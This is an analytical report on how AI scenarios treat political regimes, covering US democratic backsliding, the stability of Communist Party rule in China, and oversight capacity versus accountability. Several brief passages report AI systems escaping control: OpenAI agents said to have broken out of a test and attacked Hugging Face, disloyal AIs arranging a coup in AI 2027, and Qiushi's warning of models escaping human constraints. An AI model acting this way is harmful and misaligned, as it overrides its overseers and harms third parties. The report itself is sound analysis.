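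Two other organizations report smaller declines. Freedom House still rates the country "Free" in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Bright Line Watch surveyed 568 political scientists in July for *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

| Source | Before Trump's second term | Latest rating | How it describes the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0–1) | 0.75 in 2024 | 0.57 in 2025 | Electoral democracy |
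| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 in 2024 | 81 in 2025 | Free |
| Bright Line Watch (0–100) | 67 in November 2024 | 60 in July 2026 | 55% of experts see free elections with moderate checks |

Part of the gap comes from how the two indices combine their components. Freedom House adds up points for political rights (32 out of 40) and civil liberties (49 out of 60), so a weak Congress can lower the score only by the points assigned to it. V-Dem partly multiplies its components, so the same weakness lowers its score more. Even so, the three-point drop in the US Freedom House score tied for the largest among the 88 countries that Freedom House rates Free.

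The Bright Line Watch ratings also show a recovery that came too late to appear in the other two. They fell to a low of 53 in April 2025 and had risen to 60 by July 2026, level with the experts' rating of Mexico and far below Canada's 88. Bright Line Watch (2026) describes a continuing partial rebound in its October survey. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports a more pessimistic view among judges, leading lawyers and law professors, who put the rule of law at its lowest level in at least a decade.

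In a commentary printed with the Democracy Report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but object to the report's "inflated language" and call the boundaries between its regime categories arbitrary. They mainly dispute the claim of a global collapse, but their criticism of the categories also applies to the United States. A scenario author would do better to start from the country's component scores than from its downgrade to a lower category.

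### The dispute over competitive authoritarianism

Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) go further than V-Dem. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, an essay published in December 2025, they argue that the United States became competitively authoritarian in 2025. Their case rests on the abuse of state agencies. The administration replaced officials at the Justice Department and the FBI with loyalists, then investigated or threatened to investigate dozens of the president's critics, often over minor matters such as mortgage paperwork. It also opened inquiries into broadcasters and froze research money that Congress had approved for universities. Even targets who are never convicted have to pay lawyers, and seeing this can discourage other critics.

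The best evidence that fear has spread is that large, top-tier law firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but in only 15% in 2025. Levitsky and colleagues still think the backsliding is reversible, citing independent courts, strong state governments, professional armed forces, a united opposition and a president whose approval has stayed in the low 40s.

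The best case against the label is American Affairs' *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?*, written in June 2025 in reply to an earlier essay in which Levitsky and Way predicted this outcome. It argues that they stretched a concept they had developed from places like Milošević's Serbia and Chávez's Venezuela, where the playing field was so uneven that the opposition could hardly win without a disaster or a major government mistake. In the United States, the opposition runs many states, outspent Trump in 2024 and sues the administration with well-funded legal teams, while most large news outlets report on him aggressively. *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* instead frames the question as whether Trump is reforming the state or capturing it, since autocrats seldom dismantle a bureaucracy they could use.

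Some of this is now out of date. American Affairs found no systematic targeting of the opposition, but the campaign against Trump's critics had grown considerably by the time Levitsky and colleagues wrote. The objection about definitions has held up better, though it sets a high threshold. Poland's opposition won in 2023 after eight years of what Levitsky and colleagues consider competitive authoritarianism.

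Political scientists are divided over how to describe the United States. In the July survey, 55% chose "free and fair elections but only moderate checks", 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, and only 3% thought the checks were strong. Whichever of the first two descriptions is more accurate, a scenario set in 2026 should not begin with a Congress that reliably restrains the president.

### What the midterms settle

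In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They take control in January 2027. This is strong evidence against the bleakest view, that voters can no longer remove those in power, at least in Congress. Levitsky and colleagues most feared entrenchment if Republicans kept control of all the main branches of government after 2026, and the election result removes that condition.

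How much the result says about the label depends on what the label means. Suppose a reader borrows the experts' 41% as the initial probability that the country was competitively authoritarian. Suppose also that the opposition would win a midterm like this 90% of the time in a flawed democracy, and 60% of the time in a competitive authoritarian regime with a strong opposition. The updated probability is then:

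(0.41 × 0.6) / (0.41 × 0.6 + 0.59 × 0.9) ≈ 0.32

If such a regime would lose only 10% of the time, which is closer to American Affairs' understanding of the term, the answer falls to about 7%. The percentages are invented, but they show how both sides can cite the same election as evidence. Levitsky and colleagues always said the opposition could win.

The margins do not show that the contest was fair, because a party with a large enough lead can win an unfair one. Only 4% of experts in the July survey thought district boundaries favoured neither party. V-Dem's experts have not yet rescored the election items for 2026, and their judgment will be better evidence of fairness than the seat count.

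The presidency was not on the ballot either. The opposition's new majorities can check the president by issuing subpoenas, refusing to fund programmes and rejecting nominees, but they need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Nord and colleagues report that the administration has already cancelled spending that Congress approved and refused to follow some court orders. It will only become clear over the next two years whether the new majorities' checks work.

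### What AI scenario authors have done with this

Since the 2024 election, none of the main AI scenario sets has followed Henson in putting the strength of American democracy on an axis.

Forethought and Kulveit et al. come closest to making backsliding a driver, though both treat it as something AI causes or speeds up. *AI 2027*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, and Pavel et al. mention a power grab, tyranny or unrest but do not build a story around American backsliding. The OECD and British scenario sets do not make it a defining variable. None of these works starts with a president who had already weakened Congress before powerful AI systems arrived.

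Political scientists have forecast the political futures that AI scenarios leave out, though without considering AI. Bright Line Watch asked its experts to rate American democracy in 2032 under three possible winners of the 2028 presidential election. They expected a rating of 72 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican whom Trump had not endorsed won, and 49 if a Republican whom he had endorsed won. An AI scenario author could use these ratings as three political backgrounds for the same technical story.

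Existing scenarios would read differently depending on the choice of background. *AI 2027* assumes that by January 2027 neither Congress nor the courts can stop OpenBrain. Judging by V-Dem's scores for 2025, that looks like a good guess about Congress. But the opposition actually takes over the committees in January 2027, and in the scenario the opposition party is the one that most wants to stop AI. With a committee majority, that party would have powers to demand documents that it lacks in the minority.

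Backsliding may also affect the race with China. Carothers (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, argues that backsliding is undercutting four key elements of American power, probably for a long time. If that is right, scenarios that vary the US regime must also vary the country's lead over its rivals.

### Three branches from January 2027

The three scenario branches below all start with divided government and a classified federal AI project that relies on a few private companies. In each, a system that automates AI research appears during 2029.

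The July survey gives a rough idea of how likely these scenarios are. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of free elections with strong checks in 2032, a 41% chance of free elections with moderate checks, and a 35% chance of something worse. These outcomes match recovery, prolonged erosion and consolidation only loosely, since a country that keeps swinging between parties could fall into any of the three groups in a given year. The estimates also predate the midterms. The 35% may be too high, since Bright Line Watch corrects some of its experts' other forecasts for excessive pessimism.

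### Recovery

In this branch, Congress uses its powers from 2027, and the next president accepts limits. The timing would be typical, because Nord and colleagues find that most reversals come around the end of the first electoral cycle. A full recovery would be less typical. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, finds that few if any recovering countries have regained their earlier quality of democracy, a more pessimistic finding than V-Dem's count of U-turns since 1900. The US record falls between the two. Its liberal score dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 in Trump's first term and rose to 0.79 by 2023, regaining half the loss. If the country also regained half of what it has lost since 2023, its score would rise from 0.57 to 0.68.

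The president would still command the AI project, as presidents command other military programmes, though a law would define the project's purpose, the Senate would vet the people running it, and Congress could cut off its money. A company that received an order it thought illegal could hire a leading law firm and sue without expecting a tax investigation. But the company might have less freedom to refuse lawful orders, because a working Congress could require it to admit inspectors or delay a release. Engineers could take their concerns to a committee with some hope of protection.

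Legislators and judges with security clearances could examine the project if they had staff who understood it. Finding such staff is the weak point of this branch, because more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025 and expertise takes years to rebuild. A president who took office in January 2029 might face the milestone within months, with oversight still weak and many of the predecessor's expanded powers still available.

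### Prolonged erosion

Levitsky and colleagues think the most likely medium-term outcome is that the United States will move back and forth between dysfunctional democracy and unstable competitive authoritarianism depending on which party is in power, much as Ukraine did in the 1990s and early 2000s.

Control of the AI project would then pass from one administration to the next, and each side would fear what the other might do with it. An outgoing administration would have a motive to leave loyal staff behind or to build its preferences into the AI systems. If every new president purged the project's managers, only the companies would still know how it worked, and they could end up with more practical control than the officials who gave them orders.

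Companies would probably be cautious about defying a president, because a company that did might please the next president but would have to survive until then. Events in 2026 suggest that some would defy the government anyway and others would comply. Anthropic quarrelled openly with the Pentagon, while OpenAI accepted a delay to its model without protest. Employees would be in a similar position, since a whistleblower could find a protector in Congress only while the party opposing the president controlled a chamber.

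Oversight would come and go in the same way. From 2027, committees could subpoena the project's records, but a determined executive could contest the subpoenas until that Congress ended. Courts would see even less of the project, because judges can rule only on cases that somebody brings. Nord and colleagues cite a count of over 600 lawsuits against the administration, so judges are busy, but few people would know that a secret project had harmed them. If someone did sue, the government could ask the court to withhold evidence on national security grounds.

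### Consolidation

The midterms made this branch harder to reach. It could still happen if a Republican whom Trump endorses wins in 2028 and the party regains Congress. It could also happen if a president ignores an opposition Congress and nobody stops him or her, which would require the courts to allow it or the executive to disregard them.

The president would run the AI project through people chosen for loyalty, perhaps with a friendly technology executive, though the project might still formally belong to a department with a legal mandate. If its systems were trained to follow the chain of command, they would ultimately obey the president alone.

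The treatment of broadcasters suggests how such a government might deal with a reluctant AI company. Levitsky and colleagues describe how regulators approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to a family that supports Trump, after which CBS moved to the right. An AI company could lose contracts or permits, or be sold to a more compliant owner. It would have more leverage than a television network because the government could not easily replace its systems, but that leverage would shrink once the project could build its own successors.

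The milestone would weaken employees in the same way. Until then, a mass resignation could halt the work, but afterwards the project could continue without them, and those who left would no longer know what it was building. Friendly committees would not ask about it, and even an independent judge would have no informed witnesses.

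## What do scenarios assume about the stability of Communist Party rule in China?

Most AI scenarios treat China as a single actor with settled leadership. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer artificial general intelligence (AGI) "if China gets it first". A RAND newsletter describes the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries each choose between rushing ahead and holding back. This simplification is reasonable for studying rivalry, but it omits the possibility that one of the governments is replaced during the race, or that its generals and company bosses want different things.

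Scenarios that cover Chinese politics in more detail usually make one of three assumptions. The most common is that the Party stays in control and little changes at home, as in RAND's Cold War 2. The second is that AI strengthens the Party. The third is that AI brings it down from outside, as in *AI 2027*, where disloyal AIs arrange a coup. The main scenario sets have no story in which the Party gets into trouble for internal reasons, such as the death of a leader, while advanced AI is arriving.

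### How AGI favours China in "Authoritarian Advantage"

The fullest version of the second assumption is Authoritarian Advantage, one of eight futures described by Pavel and colleagues. China gains its lead by using AGI across its economy and society. It then wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. At home, automated surveillance lets the state control information, map people's relationships and repress dissidents selectively, "with near perfect accuracy". Chinese investment in industrial robots also pays off, and loyal AIs replace low-skilled workers.

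The United States fares much worse. Disinformation destroys trust in institutions, automation raises unemployment, and inequality and polarization contribute to unrest. The government has less money and attention for the rest of the world. It also tries to end the country's dependence on Chinese manufacturing by protecting and rebuilding domestic industry, which raises costs, slows growth and strains relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

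Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI could fix old weaknesses of authoritarian government. During the Cold War, many Western thinkers wrongly feared that Soviet planning would outperform markets. But AGI could process far more information than a Soviet ministry, and China is already experimenting with AI in urban planning. AGI could also extend existing surveillance and give the leader honest advice. Democracies would adopt it more slowly because of privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation.

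The weakest part of the scenario is its treatment of jobs. Automation causes unemployment and unrest in the United States, but in China it only makes the economy stronger. The scenario attributes this to authoritarian regimes' ability to mitigate the harm, but doesn't explain how they would do it. China has nearly 300 million rural migrant workers, many of them in the kind of factory and construction jobs that robots would take, and few have unemployment insurance. The state could order companies to keep them on, but that would give up much of the saving from automation. It could also pay laid-off workers or suppress their protests. A fairer test would give both countries the same job losses and compare how well their governments cope.

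The claim about surveillance also goes well beyond the evidence, since facial recognition in China seems to have reduced local unrest but not come close to eliminating it. The three advantages partly conflict, because planning and honest advice both need accurate information about what people want and what officials are doing, and people who know they are being watched become more careful about what they reveal.

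### Does AI solve the dictator's dilemma?

The term "dictator's dilemma" comes from Ronald Wintrobe's 1998 book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. A dictator who rules by fear can't easily tell who supports him, because frightened people will all claim to. More repression reduces open opposition but also makes declarations of loyalty less informative. Pavel and colleagues use a narrower version, in which subordinates tell the leader what he wants to hear. They suggest that AGI could solve this problem because it would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful".

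Unlike a human adviser, an AI adviser has no career to protect or family to worry about, and it could compare thousands of local reports that no leader has time to read. But its conclusions would still depend on what those reports contain.

Suppose one province in five has a serious problem, such as a failing local bank, and officials hide such problems 80% of the time. Officials in healthy provinces always report that all is well. After a reassuring report, the probability of a problem is:

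(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Even an AI that reasons perfectly would only lower its estimate of the probability of a problem from 20% to 17% after a reassuring report. It can discount the report, but it can't recover what the officials left out. If it can also see electricity use, which falls sharply in 80% of troubled provinces and 10% of healthy ones, then a sharp fall would raise the probability to about 62%, despite the reassuring report. These numbers are invented, but Chinese leaders have used this method. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, then a provincial Party chief and later premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because GDP figures were "man-made".

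AI could therefore help most with problems that leave evidence nobody has tried to fake. Once officials know what evidence the system uses, they have a reason to fake that too. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China tried a technical solution to one version of this problem by building a computer network that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide an outbreak. The network worked as designed, but doctors still answered to local superiors. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, local health officials told hospitals to clear cases with them before reporting them, The New York Times reported in 2020.

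A model trained on the Chinese internet may also underestimate public discontent, because censors have removed many complaints and writers have avoided making others. China also requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The leadership could commission a private model without these limits and train it on police files and foreign news, but the engineers building it would still fear the leader. They might hesitate to deliver a system that showed Xi Jinping his favourite policy was failing.

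Some Chinese officials see the risk. State security minister Chen Yixin lists opaque algorithms and "poisoned" data among the dangers of AI in an essay excerpted in Jinrongjie's (金融界) *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen worries that they could amplify social bias, but poisoned data could also mislead a ruler.

AI would probably ease the narrow version of the dilemma, at least on matters such as industrial output and local debt. It would probably help much less with Wintrobe's version, because loyalty produces less data than electricity use does. The people whose loyalty matters most are also best placed to learn how the system works, and so to hide disloyalty from it.

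### How secure is the Party?

Whether AI would make the Party stronger also depends on how strong it already is. It has governed since 1949 and has survived a famine, the Cultural Revolution, the protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. It has a large membership, branches throughout the state and in many private companies, and firm control of the army. China fits well with Levitsky and Way's finding that strong states and ruling parties make regimes durable, and with Little and Meng's point about autocracies with working institutions.

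The economy helps the Party less than it used to. Official growth was 5% in 2025, about half the rate of the 2000s, and the government set a target of 4.5% to 5% for 2026. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025. This is a serious problem for a government that has long justified its rule by pointing to rising living standards. But slow growth alone is a poor predictor of collapse, and unemployed young people do not necessarily organize. The most serious recent protests, in November 2022, were against Covid restrictions. The Party dropped most of them within weeks and stayed in power.

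Succession is a greater danger. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and took a third term as Party leader in 2022, when the new top leadership included no obvious heir. The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027, when he will be 74. If he stays on without naming a successor, the risk of an unplanned succession will grow with his age. Naming one would carry a different risk, because officials would begin to court the heir. Tyler Jost and Daniel Mattingly argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that uncertainty over who follows Xi is already unsettling Chinese politics.

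The Party's history supports their concern. Mao Zedong's chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, both fell from power and died before he did. Hua Guofeng succeeded Mao but soon lost power to Deng Xiaoping, who later removed two of his own proteges, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. The handovers to Hu Jintao in 2002 and to Xi in 2012 were much smoother, but they relied on norms about age and terms of office that Xi has since broken.

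However, none of these struggles ended Party rule. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlived the leader in about nine cases out of ten. A scenario author should therefore distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of the regime.

The purges in the army can support either case. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the ministry announced that the Party was also investigating the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. That left only Xi and one other of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022. A leader who can remove his top generals without visible resistance is evidently powerful. But Xi had promoted these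 men himself, so either he had misjudged them or he no longer trusted anyone with that much authority. The purges also make it more dangerous to bring him bad news.

The case for resilience looks stronger for the next few years, especially while Xi is healthy. The case for fragility rests mainly on what happens when his health fails, and it gets stronger the longer a scenario runs. The National Intelligence Council also warns that autocracies can fall suddenly after years of calm, which is another reason not to put the risk of collapse at zero.

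### What the Qiushi warning says about the Party's fears

In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually blunt warning about AI. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the essay.

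According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers read the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

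The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay about international cooperation. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines, monitoring, emergency plans and keeping AI "under human control", but doesn't call for slower development. The essay also promotes China's new World AI Cooperation Organization and criticizes countries that impose export controls. It appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Some of the alarm may therefore be diplomacy, and an official journal is weak evidence of what leaders believe in private.

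An earlier commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), suggests how the Party can take the danger seriously without doubting itself. It discusses the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary treats loss of control as a real risk but blames the American approach of letting the market lead. This implies a stronger state could prevent it, which would be an argument for more Party control over AI companies.

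Chen's essay, published two months before the one in Qiushi, is more direct about the Party's own position. The first of his six risks is to political security. He warns that, with more than 500 million AI users in China, hostile forces can cheaply mass-produce political rumours, faked video and automated comments. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese documents, explains that such campaigns could threaten the Party's leadership and governing position. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column, concludes that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Even so, China dismissed American calls to slow AI development, Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

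These writings make Authoritarian Advantage look too confident. Its rulers treat AI as a loyal servant, while Chinese officials describe a technology that enemies could turn against the Party and that might stop obeying anyone. In a more realistic scenario, the Party would probably use AI widely for policing and administration but hesitate to let it command troops. According to jacquesthibs, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. But the leaders' caution may not restrain Chinese AI companies. In the same post, jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

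### What a succession crisis would change

Suppose the 2027 Party congress gives Xi a fourth term without naming an heir. In 2029 he has a severe stroke, a few months after a Chinese company builds a system that automates AI research. Under China's constitution the vice-president takes over the presidency, but that office is largely ceremonial. Nobody automatically inherits the posts that matter, leader of the Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, so senior officials have to bargain over them.

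The most urgent question would then be whom the AI systems obey. "Inherently loyal" means little without specifying to whom. A system loyal to Xi personally would have no one able to direct it. If it were loyal to the Party leadership, the system or its engineers would have to decide which faction that was. The company's executives, who had no say in earlier successions, could become important allies.

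Control of surveillance would matter just as much. In October 1976, a month after Mao died, Hua Guofeng and a few allies secretly arranged the arrest of the radical "Gang of Four" with the help of the leadership's own guards. A plot like that would be hard to hide from an AI that read officials' messages and tracked their movements. Whoever controlled the system could stop rivals from plotting and still plot freely themselves.

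A crisis would also make it harder to reach a deal with the United States. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, let R be each country's yearly payoff when both hold back, T its payoff from racing ahead alone, and P its payoff when both race. If the game repeats every year and any betrayal ends the deal for good, holding back pays only if:

δ × s ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here δ is how much a country values next year compared with this one, and s is the chance that the deal survives another year of politics. With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and a stable leadership makes s 0.95, the left-hand side is about 0.86, and the deal holds. If a succession struggle cuts s to 0.5, the left-hand side falls to 0.45, and both countries do better by racing, even though neither has become more hostile. An American president facing an election could reduce s in the same way.

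A power struggle could slow Chinese AI development or speed it up. It might lead to purges of project managers and leave companies afraid to act without orders, or a contender might push the project faster to prove himself. The effect on the risk of war is just as hard to judge. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, Pavel and colleagues list "faltering regime control" among the fears that could push China into a desperate move, perhaps against Taiwan. But leaders who were busy watching one another, with a high command weakened by purges, might avoid starting a war.

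Judging by past successions, the most likely result is a new leader with the Party still in power, so a collapse belongs in a less likely branch. But previous winners needed generals, officials and provincial leaders to carry out their orders, and those people kept some influence over the next succession. A winner in 2029 who gained sole control of the AI systems could gradually replace those people, and might never have to bargain with the rest of the Party again.

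## Does a change of regime strengthen or weaken AI oversight?

A Chinese leader with sole control of the state's AI systems could regulate AI companies as strictly as he liked without facing any regulation himself. Such a country is hard to place on a scenario axis that runs from weak to strong governance. Governance strength is how far a state can make and enforce binding rules on AI developers and on its own use of AI. A change of regime can strengthen one kind of rule and weaken the other, so it is clearer to treat them separately. Capacity is the state's power and skill to find out what AI systems can do and to stop or change them. Accountability is the ability of courts, legislators, journalists and voters to find out what those in control are doing, and to stop or remove them.

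### Four combinations of capacity and accountability

No government clearly has plenty of both for advanced AI, but US car safety shows what that would look like. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the federal regulator crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The recovery branch for the United States would bring AI oversight closer to this model.

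Britain's AI oversight is accountable but has little capacity. Its AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, so a company could ignore it. But the institute publishes much of its work and belongs to a government that Parliament can question. It also has some influence, though only while companies cooperate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable all list weaknesses that the institute found.

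In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the classified Oversight Council can't control the company it depends on, and voters can't control the council.

China's government has the capacity to control AI companies but is not accountable for how it uses it, and an executive consolidating power elsewhere would move towards the same combination. Such an executive could appoint loyalists to run the regulators, classify the regulators' test results, and then use export rules, contracts or emergency orders to decide which companies may sell what. Each step would increase the government's power over companies and weaken outside checks on it, but would still count as progress on an axis labelled "governance".

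Parts of this have happened in the United States. Gizmodo reports that the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over military uses of AI. The government later imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Transformer attributes that decision to a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president. The government's own testers seem to have examined the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision. A government that can take a leading model off the market has considerable power over companies, but capacity also includes skill, which an executive can waste even as it gains power.

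### China's rules and three American state laws

China has tightened its AI rules almost every year since 2022, when it began requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, covering political content, discrimination and privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

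These rules bind companies far more than they bind the state. The 2023 measures do not cover systems that an organization uses without offering them to the public, which excludes most police and military uses of AI. In 2020 a law professor won a case against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had demanded visitors' face scans, but suing the police over the same technology would be much harder.

The American state laws are narrower but operate under a system of elections and courts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the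 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could matter a great deal because safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out.

State AI laws would have a big advantage in surviving the erosion of federal institutions, because a president can fire the head of a federal agency but not the attorney general of California, whom Californians elect. A president can't cancel a state law by decree either. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could override them by statute, but a draft federal bill that would have done so lost most Democrats' support over that provision, Transformer reports, and Democrats will soon control both houses.

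The more serious weakness is that states have almost no power over the federal government. If a president moved a company's best models into a classified federal project, California could not send in inspectors, and its law already lets companies withhold details from their published documents on national security grounds. State law can therefore preserve some control over companies while federal institutions decay, but it does little to control a president. It contributes most to accountability indirectly, by informing voters and Congress. Starting in 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, so they would still learn something if federal agencies stopped releasing information.

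### Six AI systems under different regimes

If regime type decided how governments use AI, the tools of democracies and autocracies should differ. *From Democracies to Autocracies* follows six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to the present day, using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative reporting. The researchers expected large differences between regimes. At each stage they looked for features that help a government coerce people, escape scrutiny, control information, punish people in advance or single out minorities.

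| System | Country | Use | Checks on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates in over 6,000 cities | Police log vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public | Officers have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | The city dropped it after bias audits |
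| Lavender | Israel, in Gaza | Identifying suspected militants | The army says analysts verify targets; investigators found they spent 20 seconds on each |
| IJOP | China, in Xinjiang | Flagging people for the police | Little public information |
| Sfera | Russia | Face payment on the Moscow metro | Biometric law exempts the security services |

The features did not correspond neatly to regime type, and repression did not require advanced AI. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected the data, but simple rules determined who was detained.

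This is good evidence that a democracy can build tools an autocrat would want, but much weaker evidence that regime type doesn't matter. The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. Their cases suggest that restraint differs. By 2022 the Moscow police had used a payment system to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Amsterdam tested its system, found that it wrongly flagged some groups more often and did worse than the existing method, and shut it down. It was the only one of the six systems that officials had formally dismantled. Six cases can't establish a pattern, but these are consistent with regime type being a moderator, with similar tools doing more or less harm depending on who can object.

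### How a successor can exploit its predecessor's safeguards

A democracy may build an AI tool with good safeguards and then elect a government that wants to abuse it. Peterson (2026) models this problem in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. When an agency uses a language model to help decide cases, it needs thresholds, records and review rules to make the results defensible. These expose anyone who openly breaks the law, but insiders can also learn from them exactly what will pass the checks.

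If a president tries to turn a traditional regulatory agency against political opponents, officials might refuse or leak the plan. If the agency instead reviews decisions through an AI system with stable criteria, a few loyal officials can submit a plan, see why the system flagged it, then revise and resubmit it until it passes.

The model has two main actors. One is "institutions", which can mean a legislature, an agency or a coalition acting in good faith. The other is the executive who takes over later, who turns out to be an autocrat with probability δ. The game has three stages:

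1. Safeguards are already in place. They limit how many attempts officials can make, keep reviewers separate from those who carry out decisions, and let courts or others reverse abuses quickly.
2. Under pressure to cut costs and delays, institutions choose the scale of AI-assisted administration, x, and how far to standardize its review, s. Larger scale requires more standardization, because people can't review every doubtful case by hand.
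3. The new executive inherits all this. An autocrat can break the rules openly or look for harmful actions that pass review.

If an autocrat takes over, the probability that democratic checks fail is:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. The exponent covers abuse within the rules. In it, μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist without the AI system, and η is how much each unit of scale and standardization adds to it. Better safeguards lower all three.

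Peterson's main result is that standardization can help at first and then do harm. In an example with invented values, x is 0.8, η is 1, μ₀ is 0.05, and F₀ falls from 40% to zero as standardization (s) increases, quickly at first and then more slowly (F₀ = 0.4 × (1 − s)²).

| Standardization (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
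| 0.25 | 23% | 22% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 36% | 43% |
| 1 | 0% | 57% | 57% |

The first steps catch blatant violations. After that, few violations are left to catch, while the system keeps getting easier for insiders to learn. A temporary crisis can also push a government past the safe point. Later democratic governments may repair only part of the damage, because it is expensive to rebuild procedures that daily services rely on.

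The model contains no data, and its main result depends on two assumptions. The first is that standardization leaves many legal grey areas, though Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules could also shrink the space for abuse. The second is that standardization increases both record-keeping and predictability. A government that kept full records for outside auditors but limited insiders' attempts would get most of the benefit with less of the danger. The model also assumes that the line between legal and illegal is already set when the autocrat arrives, but in practice a court can move it.

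### What happened to the US testing centre

The main US body for testing advanced AI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of its core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and that looked right for a while. In January 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that by May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

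The centre's position worsened that spring. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not explain why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

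Meanwhile, some of the work went to the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, but the order doesn't require a licence. It doesn't mention the centre, though officials must consult the head of NIST.

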